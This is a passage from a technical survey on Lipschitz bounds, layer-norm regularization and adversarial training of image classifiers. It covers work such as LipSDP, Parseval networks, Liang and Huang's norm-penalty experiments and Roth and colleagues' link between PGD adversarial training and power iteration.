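Every ReLU network has versions like this example. Multiplying the weights and offset going into a ReLU unit by ten, and dividing the weights going out by ten, leaves the network's function unchanged. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, use this to prove that any ReLU network has an equivalent version whose product bound is as large as one likes. Two networks can therefore give the same output on every image, and be equally robust, with very different layer norms. This is a reason for caution about any experiment that infers robustness from layer norms.

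Rescaling can also tighten the bound. In the two-layer example, rescaling both units turns both matrices into the identity, and the product falls from 100 to the correct value of 1. On a three-layer digit classifier, Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling and lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds.

The bound seems to be much looser for ordinary networks than for networks trained to keep it small. In a small ordinary network tested by Tsuzuku and colleagues, it was about 40 times the steepest slope that a search could find. After Lipschitz-margin training, the factor was 1.42. The search may have missed steeper places, so the true factors could be lower. In earlier papers cited by Kuang and colleagues, the factor ranges from 100 to more than $10^{20}$. Kuang and colleagues argue that training against the bound can remove much of this looseness. Using the plain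 product bound and a new activation function made of sines and cosines, they trained networks that beat several more elaborate methods on most of their tests.

### What tighter estimates gain and cost

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. The product bound is an upper bound that uses only the fact that an activation never enlarges a change in its input. ReLU also never reverses a change, so if its input rises by $a$, its output rises by between 0 and $a$. Upper bounds that use this extra fact can be tighter.

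A network with two hidden units shows what this is worth. Let $f(x) = \phi(3x+b_1) - \phi(2x+b_2)$. The layer norms are $\sqrt{13}$ and $\sqrt2$, so the product bound is about 5.10. Suppose $x$ changes by $d$, and the outputs of the two units change by $p$ and $q$. Since $p$ lies between 0 and $3d$, the product $p(3d-p)$ cannot be negative, and neither can $q(2d-q)$. Now

$$9d^2 - (p-q)^2 = 2\,p(3d-p) + 3\,q(2d-q) + (p+q-3d)^2 + q^2 .$$

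Nothing on the right can be negative, so the output change $|p-q|$ is at most $3|d|$, and 3 is a valid Lipschitz bound.

The proof depends on choosing the multipliers 2 and 3. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which automates the search for such multipliers. It gives each hidden unit a non-negative multiplier and looks for the smallest bound that can be proved with such a sum. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) shows that one choice of multipliers gives the product bound, so the optimum is never worse than the product.

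Fazlyab and colleagues also proposed a variant with multipliers for pairs of units, meant to give a more accurate bound, but it is invalid. In *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample, a network with two hidden units and a true constant of about 1 for which the variant would certify any constant, however small. The versions with one multiplier per unit or per layer are valid.

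The drawback is computing time. With one multiplier per unit, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. They also bounded a network with 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, but only by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which makes the result somewhat looser. The convolutional layer described earlier has 65,536 outputs, far more than any of these layers.

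Later work has mostly gone into reducing this cost:

- *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) exploits the many zeros in LipSDP's matrix and gets identical estimates.
- ECLipsE splits the problem into a small one for each layer, so its running time grows only linearly with depth. Its memory use does not grow with depth at all, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes.
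- ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small problems with explicit formulas. It is faster and looser, and Syed and Hu derived a family of similar formulas that improve on it.

For the digit classifier with a product bound of 26.78, ECLipsE computed a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. The lower bound makes every certified distance 1.5 times as long. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling alone achieved more than half of this improvement in about a tenth of the time.

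All these global methods ignore the offsets. In the two-unit example with ReLU, the true constant is 1 if both offsets are zero, because the units switch on together and their slopes partly cancel. Other offsets can leave an interval where only the first unit is on, which makes the constant 3. LipSDP returns 3 in both cases. Kuang and colleagues show that this error can grow in proportion to the number of units in wide layers, and that it compounds over the layers.

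### Flat near the data, steep between classes

The certificate requires only a bound on the slope near the image $x$. If $L_r$ bounds the slope within distance $r$ of $x$, no perturbation shorter than both $r$ and $m/(\sqrt2\,L_r)$ can change the prediction. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes such local bounds by finding which inputs each unit can receive from the neighbourhood of $x$. A ReLU unit that cannot switch there has a fixed slope of 0 or 1. Whether it can switch depends on the offsets, so they now affect the bound. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian.

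The gap between local and global constants, described earlier for an ideal robust classifier, has no upper limit. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an example in which the output jumps halfway between two training points of different classes, so no finite global constant exists. Liang and Huang prove a related result for neural networks: a robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. A large global constant therefore isn't evidence that a network lacks robustness. But the gap isn't always wide in practice. In the ordinary network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, the steepest slope found anywhere was only 1.13 times the slope near the data.

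Does an accurate classifier have to be steep near the data? Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that it does not if the classes lie far enough apart. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. Give each class $i$ the score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \mathcal X^{(i)}),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ is the set of all images of that class, and predict the class with the lowest score. Moving $x$ by some distance changes its distance to any set by no more than that, so each score has Lipschitz constant at most $1/r$. An image of class $y$ has score 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. A perturbation shorter than $r$ raises the first by less than 1 and lowers the others by less than 1, so class $y$ still wins. The theorem speaks of a local constant, but the argument holds at every $x$,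 so for separated classes even a small global constant is compatible with perfect accuracy.

Yang and colleagues then measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Closest test and training images of different classes | Closest training images of different classes | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
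| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The theorem requires a separation of at least twice the perturbation budget, and all four datasets meet this requirement. SVHN has the smallest margin, with a separation of 0.094 against the required 0.062. Yang and colleagues first removed a few bad examples from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, mainly duplicate images with conflicting labels.

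These are distances between the images in the collections, and other images of the same classes may lie closer together. A more serious limitation is that the classifier in the proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, while training uses only a finite sample. Yang and colleagues trained networks on the test images as well as the training images to show that ordinary architectures can represent a suitable classifier. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. Without the test images, adversarial training reached about 93% accuracy under attack on the training set and 43.5% on the test set.

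Their measurements also show that the constant is a poor guide to robustness without the margin. They searched for the largest ratio of output change to input change around each CIFAR-10 test image, and averaged the results. Ordinary training gave an average of 426 and no robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 26. But a penalty on the gradient of the loss gave 28.5 with 21.3% robust accuracy, while a weak setting of TRADES gave almost the same average, 28.0, with twice the robust accuracy, 43.7%.

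Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised the robust accuracy of the strongest TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%. It also cut the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 43 to 26 percentage points. With plain adversarial training, dropout narrowed the gap too, but robust accuracy stayed at about 43%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalization as the difficulty in learning robust classifiers, and emphasizes the amount of training data.

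## Do small layer norms and robustness go together?

If small layer norms and robustness go together, penalizing the norms should raise robust accuracy even without adversarial training, and adversarial training should produce networks with small norms. For ordinary convolutional networks, the evidence is mostly against both predictions. But most of it concerns the norms of single layers, which batch normalization makes hard to interpret.

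### Parseval networks

Moustapha Cissé and colleagues made an early positive claim in 2017. *Parseval Networks* starts from a bound on the loss under attack. When the logits move by some ℓ2 distance, the usual classification loss changes by at most $\sqrt2$ times that distance. If the network has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε can therefore add at most $\sqrt2\,\Lambda\varepsilon$ to the loss:

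$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{clean}} + \sqrt2\,\Lambda\,\varepsilon .$$

For $\Lambda = 1$ and ε = 0.5, the attack adds at most 0.71 to the loss. This bound is only useful if the clean loss stays low. A network with $\Lambda = 0$ gives the same output for every image, so attacks add nothing, but its average loss on ten equally common classes is at least $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

A Parseval network keeps all the singular values of each hidden layer close to one, not only the largest. After every ordinary update of the weights, training applies a second update:

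$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)\,W - \beta\, W W^\top W .$$

The matrix $WW^\top W$ has the same singular directions as $W$, but its singular values are the cubes of those of $W$, so the update changes each singular value σ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$. This shrinks values slightly above one and enlarges values below one. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.5 becomes 1.31 and a value of 0.5 becomes 0.54. The method needs no power iteration. For convolutions, it applies the update to the rearranged kernel and then divides the output by a constant that accounts for overlapping patches, so the true norm is at most about one. A Parseval network also takes a weighted average of the outputs of several layers where an ordinary network would add them. The method applies only weight decay to the last layer.

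Cissé and colleagues reported that these networks matched the best clean accuracy of the time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and were more robust than the same networks without the constraint. Combining the constraint with adversarial training made networks more robust than either method alone did. Liang and Huang point out that, in the same results, the gains in robustness are slight in most cases and robustness falls in some. In the SVHN comparison by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the Parseval network also did slightly worse under attack than a network trained with plain weight decay.

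### Norm penalties on four ordinary classifiers

Liang and Huang ran a broader test on CIFAR-10 with four convolutional networks. VGG-11 is a plain stack of layers, ResNet-18 has residual blocks, SENet-18 also learns to reweight its channels, and RegNetX-200MF is a small network from a more recent family. They trained each one on unaltered images for 120 passes through the data, with weight decay, singular value clipping or their own method, norm decay, at several strengths. They attacked the trained networks with AutoAttack.

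Every network had a robust accuracy of about zero against attacks with ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so none of the norm limits protected against attacks of the usual size. Adversarial training typically gives 40% to 50% robust accuracy against such attacks. Liang and Huang had to lower the budget to 1/255 to see any differences between the networks. The table lists some of the robust accuracies at that budget, in percent.

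| Method and strength | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | SENet-18 | RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm limit | 60.2 | 37.0 | 35.7 | 34.8 |
| Weight decay, $10^{-2}$ | 56.3 | 28.2 | 23.5 | 23.7 |
| Weight decay, $10^{-4}$ | 60.6 | 33.9 | 37.0 | 30.0 |
| Clipping at 0.5 | 48.8 | 35.2 | 30.5 | 27.7 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 54.1 | 43.2 | 35.2 | 29.0 |
| (1,1)-norm decay, $10^{-2}$ | 56.5 | 24.5 | 33.6 | 29.2 |
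| (1,1)-norm decay, $10^{-4}$ | 61.1 | 38.3 | 38.2 | 28.1 |
| (∞,∞)-norm decay, $10^{-2}$ | 56.9 | 20.0 | 28.6 | 23.2 |
| (∞,∞)-norm decay, $10^{-4}$ | 60.8 | 38.9 | 37.6 | 27.9 |

Weight decay at $10^{-2}$, norm decay at $10^{-2}$ and clipping at 0.5 each lowered robust accuracy on every network. The largest drop was on ResNet-18, from 37.0% to 20.0% with (∞,∞)-norm decay. Milder limits had mixed effects. Of the 64 combinations of network, method and strength in the main experiment, 22 raised robust accuracy, but only three raised it by more than three points. All three were on ResNet-18, where clipping at 1.5 gave 43.2%. Every limit lowered robust accuracy on RegNetX.

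Many of these differences may be due to chance. Liang and Huang report one figure per setting and don't give the spread over repeated training runs. Weight decay of $10^{-5}$ should hardly affect the weights, yet it coincided with a rise from 37.0% to 40.9% on ResNet-18 and a fall from 34.8% to 31.0% on RegNetX. If random variation caused those shifts, differences of about four points elsewhere are weak evidence of a real effect.

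The results don't support a simple rule that smaller norms hurt, either. Still stronger limits left the network less robust than no limit in 13 of 16 cases. But clipping at 0.1 gave ResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 44.1%, its highest in the experiment, while its clean accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. SENet-18 reached a robust accuracy of 42.3% with (1,1)-norm decay of $10^{-1}$, although its clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 78.0%.

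The clean accuracies show that the limits did affect training. Weight decay of $10^{-2}$ raised clean accuracy on all four networks by one to two points and lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with restricted weights can keep classifying the images correctly only if its output is less flat around them. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure the networks' local Lipschitz constants or margins.

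### Batch normalization and the measured norms

All four networks contained batch normalization, which can cancel a reduction in the norm of the convolution before it. Liang and Huang tracked the norm of each batch normalization layer (its largest ratio of γ to standard deviation) and found that it "explodes" in some runs with norm limits, apparently compensating for the convolutions' smaller norms. The penalties may therefore have reduced the convolutions' norms without making the network as a whole less sensitive.

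Liang and Huang tested this possibility by combining norm decay with a cap of 5 on the norm of every batch normalization layer. Robustness still did not improve consistently. The best result for VGG-11 rose to 64.9%, and the best for ResNet-18 was 39.6%, but SENet-18 and RegNetX were less robust than their unrestricted versions at every strength of norm decay. They concluded that regularizing norms does not work as a defence.

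One pair of runs suggests that the compensation was real. With (1,1)-norm decay of $10^{-2}$, ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 92.5% when batch normalization was free to grow. With the cap, the same penalty reduced it to 10.4%, which is about what guessing gives. The likeliest explanation is that the network had tolerated the penalty only because batch normalization restored the scale of its signals. (The cap could also have disrupted training in some other way, and under (∞,∞)-norm decay of the same strength it made almost no difference to clean accuracy.)

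The cap is also loose. Ten batch normalization layers with norm 5 can together stretch a vector by a factor of nearly ten million, so the network's sensitivity still depends on how small the convolutions' norms are. Finding out whether the penalties lowered this sensitivity would require measuring the norm of each convolution combined with the batch normalization after it, or the network's Jacobian at the images. Without those measurements, the experiment is good evidence that common norm penalties fail to make ordinary classifiers robust, but much weaker evidence about networks whose overall Lipschitz constant is small. Lipschitz-margin training, for example, did improve robustness against ℓ2 attacks.

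### Penalizing only the hidden layers

A more recent experiment had a better result with a small change to the old penalty. In *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024) studied networks that first learn general features and later get a new last layer for a specific task. They asked which layers to penalize to keep the features robust.

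Let $\Phi(x)$ be the features, meaning the output of the last hidden layer, and let $w_c$ be the last layer's weights for class $c$. Ignoring offsets, the correct class $c$ leads a wrong class $k$ by $(w_c-w_k)\cdot\Phi(x)$. Let $G$ be the largest spectral norm that the Jacobian of $\Phi$ reaches near $x$. A change of length $\|\delta\|_2$ then moves the features by at most $G\|\delta\|_2$, and reduces the lead by at most $\|w_c-w_k\|_2\,G\,\|\delta\|_2$. To make class $k$ win, the attacker therefore needs

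$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{(w_c-w_k)\cdot\Phi(x)}{\|w_c-w_k\|_2\; G} .$$

Rescaling the last layer doesn't change this bound, just as it didn't change the earlier certificate. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty covers all the layers, so training can lower it by shrinking the last one without improving the bound. Yang and colleagues tested this penalty on a toy network with two inputs and eight hidden units. It mostly shrank the last layer, left the hidden layer large and hardly moved the boundary between the classes. Yang and colleagues' own penalty, which sums the squared spectral norms of the hidden layers only, moved the boundary further from the training points in the same network.

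They then measured, for up to 1,000 test images per network, the length of the smallest ℓ2 change that fooled the classifier. The attack they used, Tangent Attack, sees only the predicted labels and searches for the nearest point with a different one. They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds:

- On handwritten digits, with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the new penalty increased the average distance more than the full penalty did and cost less clean accuracy. When they discarded the last layer and trained a new one on the fixed features, the gain in robustness remained and the loss of accuracy disappeared.
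- On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, both penalties improved clean accuracy and the average distance. The difference between the two penalties was small. Most of the gain came from images that had been very close to the decision boundary.
- When a ResNet-18 learned its CIFAR-10 features without labels, the gain was small.
- When a ResNet-50 first trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and then adapted to CIFAR-10, using the penalty in the first stage made it substantially more robust. Using a penalty in the second stage typically made it less robust. All versions had about 96% clean accuracy.

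These results are compatible with the near-zero accuracies that Liang and Huang found, because the average distance can rise while attacks of the usual size still succeed on nearly every image. Yang and colleagues do not report how many images are still classified correctly under attacks of a fixed size. Their distances are also upper estimates, since a stronger attack might find a smaller change that works. They did not compare their networks with adversarially trained ones, and name that comparison as future work.

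The bound also doesn't explain why the penalty works. Multiplying the features by a constant scales $\Phi(x)$ and $G$ equally, so it doesn't affect the bound either. A network could therefore lower the new penalty by shrinking all its features while its last layer grows to compensate. In the experiments, training evidently led to more useful solutions at least some of the time.

### Layer norms after adversarial training

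The other way to test the link is to start from robust networks and measure their norms. Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with PGD, adversarial logit pairing and TRADES, and computed the (∞,∞)-norm of each layer. The adversarially trained networks had norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks, with the greatest per-layer increases in SENet-18 and RegNetX. Yet the adversarially trained networks were much more robust under AutoAttack at 8/255, so small layer norms are not necessary for robustness in practice.

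It is less clear that adversarial training itself makes the norms larger, because the learning rates may have differed. Liang and Huang used an initial rate of 0.1 for adversarial training, against 0.01 in the earlier experiments, and do not state whether they retrained the ordinary networks at the higher rate. With batch normalization, the learning rate can affect the size of the weights directly. Multiplying a convolution's weights $W$ by a constant leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the gradient $g$ is perpendicular to $W$. A plain gradient step at learning rate η therefore always makes the weights longer:

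$$\|W-\eta g\|_F^2 = \|W\|_F^2 + \eta^2\|g\|_F^2 .$$

As the weights grow, the gradient shrinks in proportion. Without weight decay, the length of the weights after many steps then grows roughly as $\sqrt\eta$, so a tenfold learning rate makes them about three times as long. Adversarial training could lengthen them further because its loss usually stays higher than that of ordinary training, so the gradients stay larger and each step adds more length. Neither effect indicates how strongly the finished network responds to a change in its input. Liang and Huang did not test this inference from the properties of batch normalization, but it is a reason not to read the larger norms as a cause of robustness.

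Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, measured the spread of all the singular values in each layer. They trained ResNet-56 networks with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was lower at the largest budget than at the smallest in about 41 layers, by 0.116 on average, and higher in about 14 layers, by 0.031. The standard deviation was around one in most layers, so stronger adversarial training typically reduced the spread by about a tenth. Wen and colleagues argue that more even singular values smooth the network's response in all directions, because a layer with equal singular values stretches every change by the same factor.

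Singular values can be more even without being smaller. A matrix with singular values 3 and 3 has no spread and a spectral norm of 3, while one with values 2 and 0 has a spread of 1 and a norm of 2. The comparison also uses only weaker and stronger adversarial training, with no ordinary network as a baseline. The result is therefore compatible with the large norms Liang and Huang found.

Wen and colleagues also found that larger training budgets moved the margins of the test images closer to zero. The networks became less confident, and more images ended up slightly on the wrong side of the boundary. Yet an attack changed the loss less. On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 4/255, the largest loss increase the attack found averaged 0.134 for the network trained at 4/255 and 0.089 for the one trained at 16/255. The networks became more robust even though their margins shrank, which the layer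 norms alone would not show and which is possible if the networks' sensitivity near the images fell by more.

In a further experiment, they added spectral normalization to the adversarial training, resetting the layers' norms to a chosen value after each pass through the data. Without a tight limit, the gap between training and test error on CIFAR-10 grew with the attack budget, but under the tightest limits it shrank. This gap measures overfitting, and it can also shrink because the network fits the training images less well.

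### Can a network have large norms and still be robust?

Liang and Huang also give a theoretical argument. The belief that large layer norms make a network fragile relies on a chain of steps:

1. Large layer norms give the network a large global Lipschitz constant.
2. A large global constant means a large local constant near the images.
3. A large local constant means that a small perturbation changes the output enough to change the prediction, so robust accuracy falls.

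They prove that the first two steps can fail. Their Proposition 1 constructs a network whose layers have arbitrarily large norms but whose Lipschitz constant is zero. Two layers are enough:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1000 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1000\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer passes on only the first coordinate, and the second layer passes on only the second, so the output is always zero. This network is useless as a classifier, but the first step also fails for useful networks, because rescaling the units of any ReLU network can make the product of its layer norms arbitrarily large without changing its output.

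Proposition 2 concerns the second step. It assumes that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, so the regions an attacker can reach from each class do not overlap. Liang and Huang first show that, under this assumption, some neural network has perfect robust accuracy. For simplicity, their network has a single output, and the predicted class is the whole number nearest to it. The ideal classifier is constant on each class's region, and a large enough network can approximate it as closely as needed.

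They then add a steep rise in the network's output far from the data, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The target output is −1.1 in a region where all the input values lie between 2 and 3, and 0.1 in a second region that begins just beyond 3. If a network matches these targets to within 0.1, its output must rise by at least 1 between the two regions. Moving the regions closer together can make the slope between them arbitrarily steep, while the predictions on real and attacked images stay correct.

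The second step would still fail if the constant counted only valid images, those with pixel values between 0 and 1. That restriction would exclude this cliff, but the regions around the classes are closed and separate, so they cannot fill the whole range of valid images, and the same construction works in a gap between them.

The two propositions show that a network can be perfectly robust despite large norms and a large global constant, but not that training produces such networks. In practice, the link between the layer norms and the global constant seems weaker than the link between the global and local constants. In the small ordinary network that Tsuzuku and colleagues measured, the product of the layer norms was far too high an estimate of the global constant. But the steepest slope they found anywhere was close to the steepest one near the data, so in this network a large global constant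 did mean a large local one.

The propositions also aren't evidence against small norms, which always keep the local constants small if the limit includes batch normalization. But a norm penalty doesn't stop the margins from shrinking too. Liang and Huang suggest that training should instead control the local constant near the images.

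## In what sense is adversarial training operator-norm regularization?

Adversarial training may already control the local Lipschitz constant near the images, without a separate penalty. Roth and colleagues proved that, under strict conditions, one form of adversarial training using PGD is equivalent to penalizing an operator norm of the Jacobian at each training input. The most common form of adversarial training does not meet all of these conditions.

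### The linear precedent

A similar result for linear regression is older. Let $X$ be a data matrix with one row per example, $y$ the values to predict, $\beta$ the model's coefficients and $r = y - X\beta$ its errors. An attacker may add to $X$ any matrix $\Delta$ with spectral norm at most λ. Then

$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_2\le\lambda}\|r-\Delta\beta\|_2 \;=\; \|r\|_2+\lambda\|\beta\|_2 .$$

The attacker cannot exceed the right-hand side, because $\Delta\beta$ has length at most $\lambda\|\beta\|_2$, but can reach it by choosing $\Delta$ so that $-\Delta\beta$ points in the direction of $r$. For example, if the errors are $(3,4)$, the coefficients have length 2, and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the attacker can raise the error from 5 to at most 5.2. Minimizing the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimizing the ordinary error plus a penalty on the coefficients.

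Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, prove this for any two norms, provided that the attacker's budget is measured in the matching operator norm. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, had shown that if the attacker may change each column of $X$ by a limited ℓ2 length, the penalty becomes the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, as in Lasso. They also proved a similar result for support vector machines in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008). The attacker in that result has one budget for the whole training set and may use all of it on a single example, as the formula in *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) shows.

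Adversarial training gives every example its own budget, and then the equality can fail even for a linear model. With squared error, the worst case for example $i$ is

$$(|r_i|+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*)^2 = r_i^2+2\varepsilon|r_i|\,\|\beta\|_*+\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the norm dual to the attacker's (ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget, ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget). The middle term depends on the error as well as the coefficients, so this is no longer a loss plus a separate penalty. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) makes the same point, although the solutions are similar to those of penalized regression in some settings. Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that when the equality fails, the robust problem and the penalized problem may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

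### Two training problems

Roth and colleagues avoid the middle term by choosing a different loss for the attacker. Their attacker ignores the correct label and tries to move the logits as far as possible from their values on the clean image. The trainer then solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x^*-x\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x)-f(x^*)\|_q\Big].$$

The problem they compare it with has no attacker, only a penalty on the Jacobian at each training input:

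$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\tilde\lambda\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}\Big].$$

The proof starts from the shape of a ReLU network. For a given input, each layer of ReLUs acts as a diagonal matrix $\Phi_k$, with ones for the units that are on and zeros for the rest. The Jacobian is the product

$$J(x)=W_K\,\Phi_{K-1}\,W_{K-1}\cdots\Phi_1\,W_1 .$$

All inputs that switch on the same units share this matrix. They form a region of the input space on which the network is exactly linear, apart from a constant offset. Now assume that the attacker's whole budget fits inside the region around $x$. Then $f(x+\delta)-f(x)=J\delta$ for every allowed change, and

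$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_q=\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}$$

by the definition of the operator norm. The two training problems are identical if $\tilde\lambda=\lambda\varepsilon$.

If the attacker always found the true maximum, the proof could end here, and it would hold for any $p$ and $q$. But in practice the attacker takes a limited number of PGD steps, and the trainer estimates the norm with a limited number of power iterations. Most of the proof shows that these two approximations are also the same.

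### From PGD to power iteration

Let $\delta_{k-1}$ be the attacker's change after $k-1$ steps. The next step begins with a forward pass, which gives the resulting change in the logits, $z=f(x+\delta_{k-1})-f(x)$. The attacker wants to increase $\|z\|_q$. The direction in which this norm grows fastest is

$$u_k=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(z)\odot|z|^{q-1}}{\|z\|_q^{q-1}} ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. For $q=2$ this is $z$ divided by its length, and for $q=1$ it is the vector of signs. For $q=\infty$ only the largest entry counts. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is $g=J^\top u_k$, which a backward pass computes.

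Next, the attacker converts the gradient into a step $v_k$ of ℓp length one. The best choice is the vector whose product with $g$ is largest. Hölder's inequality, which bounds $v^\top g$ by the product of the two vectors' dual norms, yields

$$v_k=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\odot|g|^{p^*-1}}{\|g\|_{p^*}^{p^*-1}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1 .$$

For an ℓ2 budget this is $g$ divided by its length, and for an ℓ∞ budget it is the sign of each entry of $g$, as in the earlier PGD formula. For an ℓ1 budget the whole step goes into the input coordinate with the largest gradient.

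The attacker then moves by $\alpha v_k$ and projects back into the budget. For an ℓ2 budget, once the step is long enough to leave the ball, the result is

$$\delta_k=\varepsilon\,\frac{\delta_{k-1}+\alpha v_k}{\|\delta_{k-1}+\alpha v_k\|_2}\;\longrightarrow\;\varepsilon v_k\quad\text{as }\alpha\to\infty .$$

With a very long step, the old position $\delta_{k-1}$ is negligible compared with $\alpha v_k$, and the projection leaves only the new direction, scaled to length ε. For an ℓ∞ budget, a step of 2ε is long enough, because every entry of $\delta_{k-1}$ lies between −ε and ε, and the step takes each entry with a nonzero gradient to one of those bounds.

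It follows that the previous change was $\delta_{k-1}=\varepsilon v_{k-1}$, and so $z=\varepsilon Jv_{k-1}$. The factor ε disappears when the attacker normalizes. For $p=q=2$, one step of the attack is now

$$u_k=\frac{Jv_{k-1}}{\|Jv_{k-1}\|_2},\qquad v_k=\frac{J^\top u_k}{\|J^\top u_k\|_2},$$

which is one round of power iteration for the spectral norm. For other values of $p$ and $q$, the two normalizations change to the formulas above, and the result is the corresponding iteration for the (p,q)-operator norm.

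The weight updates also agree. When the attack stops at a direction $v$, it adds $\lambda\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_q=\lambda\varepsilon\|Jv\|_q$ to the loss. This is $\tilde\lambda$ times the norm estimate that power iteration would produce from the same start after the same number of rounds.

The attack cannot start at the clean image, because $z$ is zero there and the norm has no gradient at zero. PGD's usual random starting point avoids this problem.

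### A run on a small matrix

The two-by-two Jacobian from the first section shows the iteration at work:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The iteration starts from $v_0=(1,0)$. The forward pass gives $Jv_0=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $u_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The backward pass gives $J^\top u_1=(5,4)$, which is rescaled to length one to give the new direction $(5,4)/\sqrt{41}$. The next round begins by multiplying this direction by $J$.

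| Round | Direction $v$ | Output $Jv$ | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 0) | (3, 4) | 5 |
| 1 | (0.78, 0.62) | (2.34, 6.25) | 6.67 |
| 2 | (0.72, 0.70) | (2.15, 6.35) | 6.71 |

The direction approaches the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and the stretch approaches the spectral norm, 6.708. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 moves the logits by 0.5 at the start, then by 0.667 and 0.671. Convergence is fast because each round, before rescaling, multiplies the component along this diagonal by 45 and the component along the other diagonal by 5, so the second component shrinks ninefold relative to the first.

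Roth and colleagues use this picture to explain why two defences that need less computation don't protect well against iterative attacks. Training with the fast gradient method and penalizing the gradient of the loss with respect to the input each correspond to a single forward and backward pass. They argue that one pass generally doesn't find the most stretched direction accurately enough. A network trained this way could stay highly sensitive in a direction that an attack with more iterations would find.

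In the table, the gap is tiny because one round already reaches 99.5% of the maximum. The gap is larger when the starting direction is almost perpendicular to the most stretched one. Starting from the direction of $(1,-0.9)$, for example, the stretch is 2.26 at first, 3.51 after one round and 6.55 after two. How much the extra rounds add also depends on how far apart the singular values are.

Roth and colleagues also expect, but do not prove, that a penalty on the Jacobian's Frobenius norm will work less well than one on its spectral norm. They mistakenly describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of all the singular values, when it is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the matrix above, the Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{45+5}\approx7.07$, while the sum of the singular values, which is the nuclear norm, is 8.94. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because the Frobenius norm is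 still only an upper bound on the spectral norm, and a penalty on it also constrains directions that the attacker would not choose.

### What the conditions exclude

The assumption that the budget fits inside one linear region is the hardest to satisfy. Consider a network with a single input and the output $10\,\phi(x-0.1)$, where $\phi$ is the ReLU. At $x=0$ the unit is off, so the Jacobian is zero. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can switch the unit on and raise the output by 1. Adversarial training would include that change in its loss if the attack found it, whereas the Jacobian penalty at $x=0$ would be zero.

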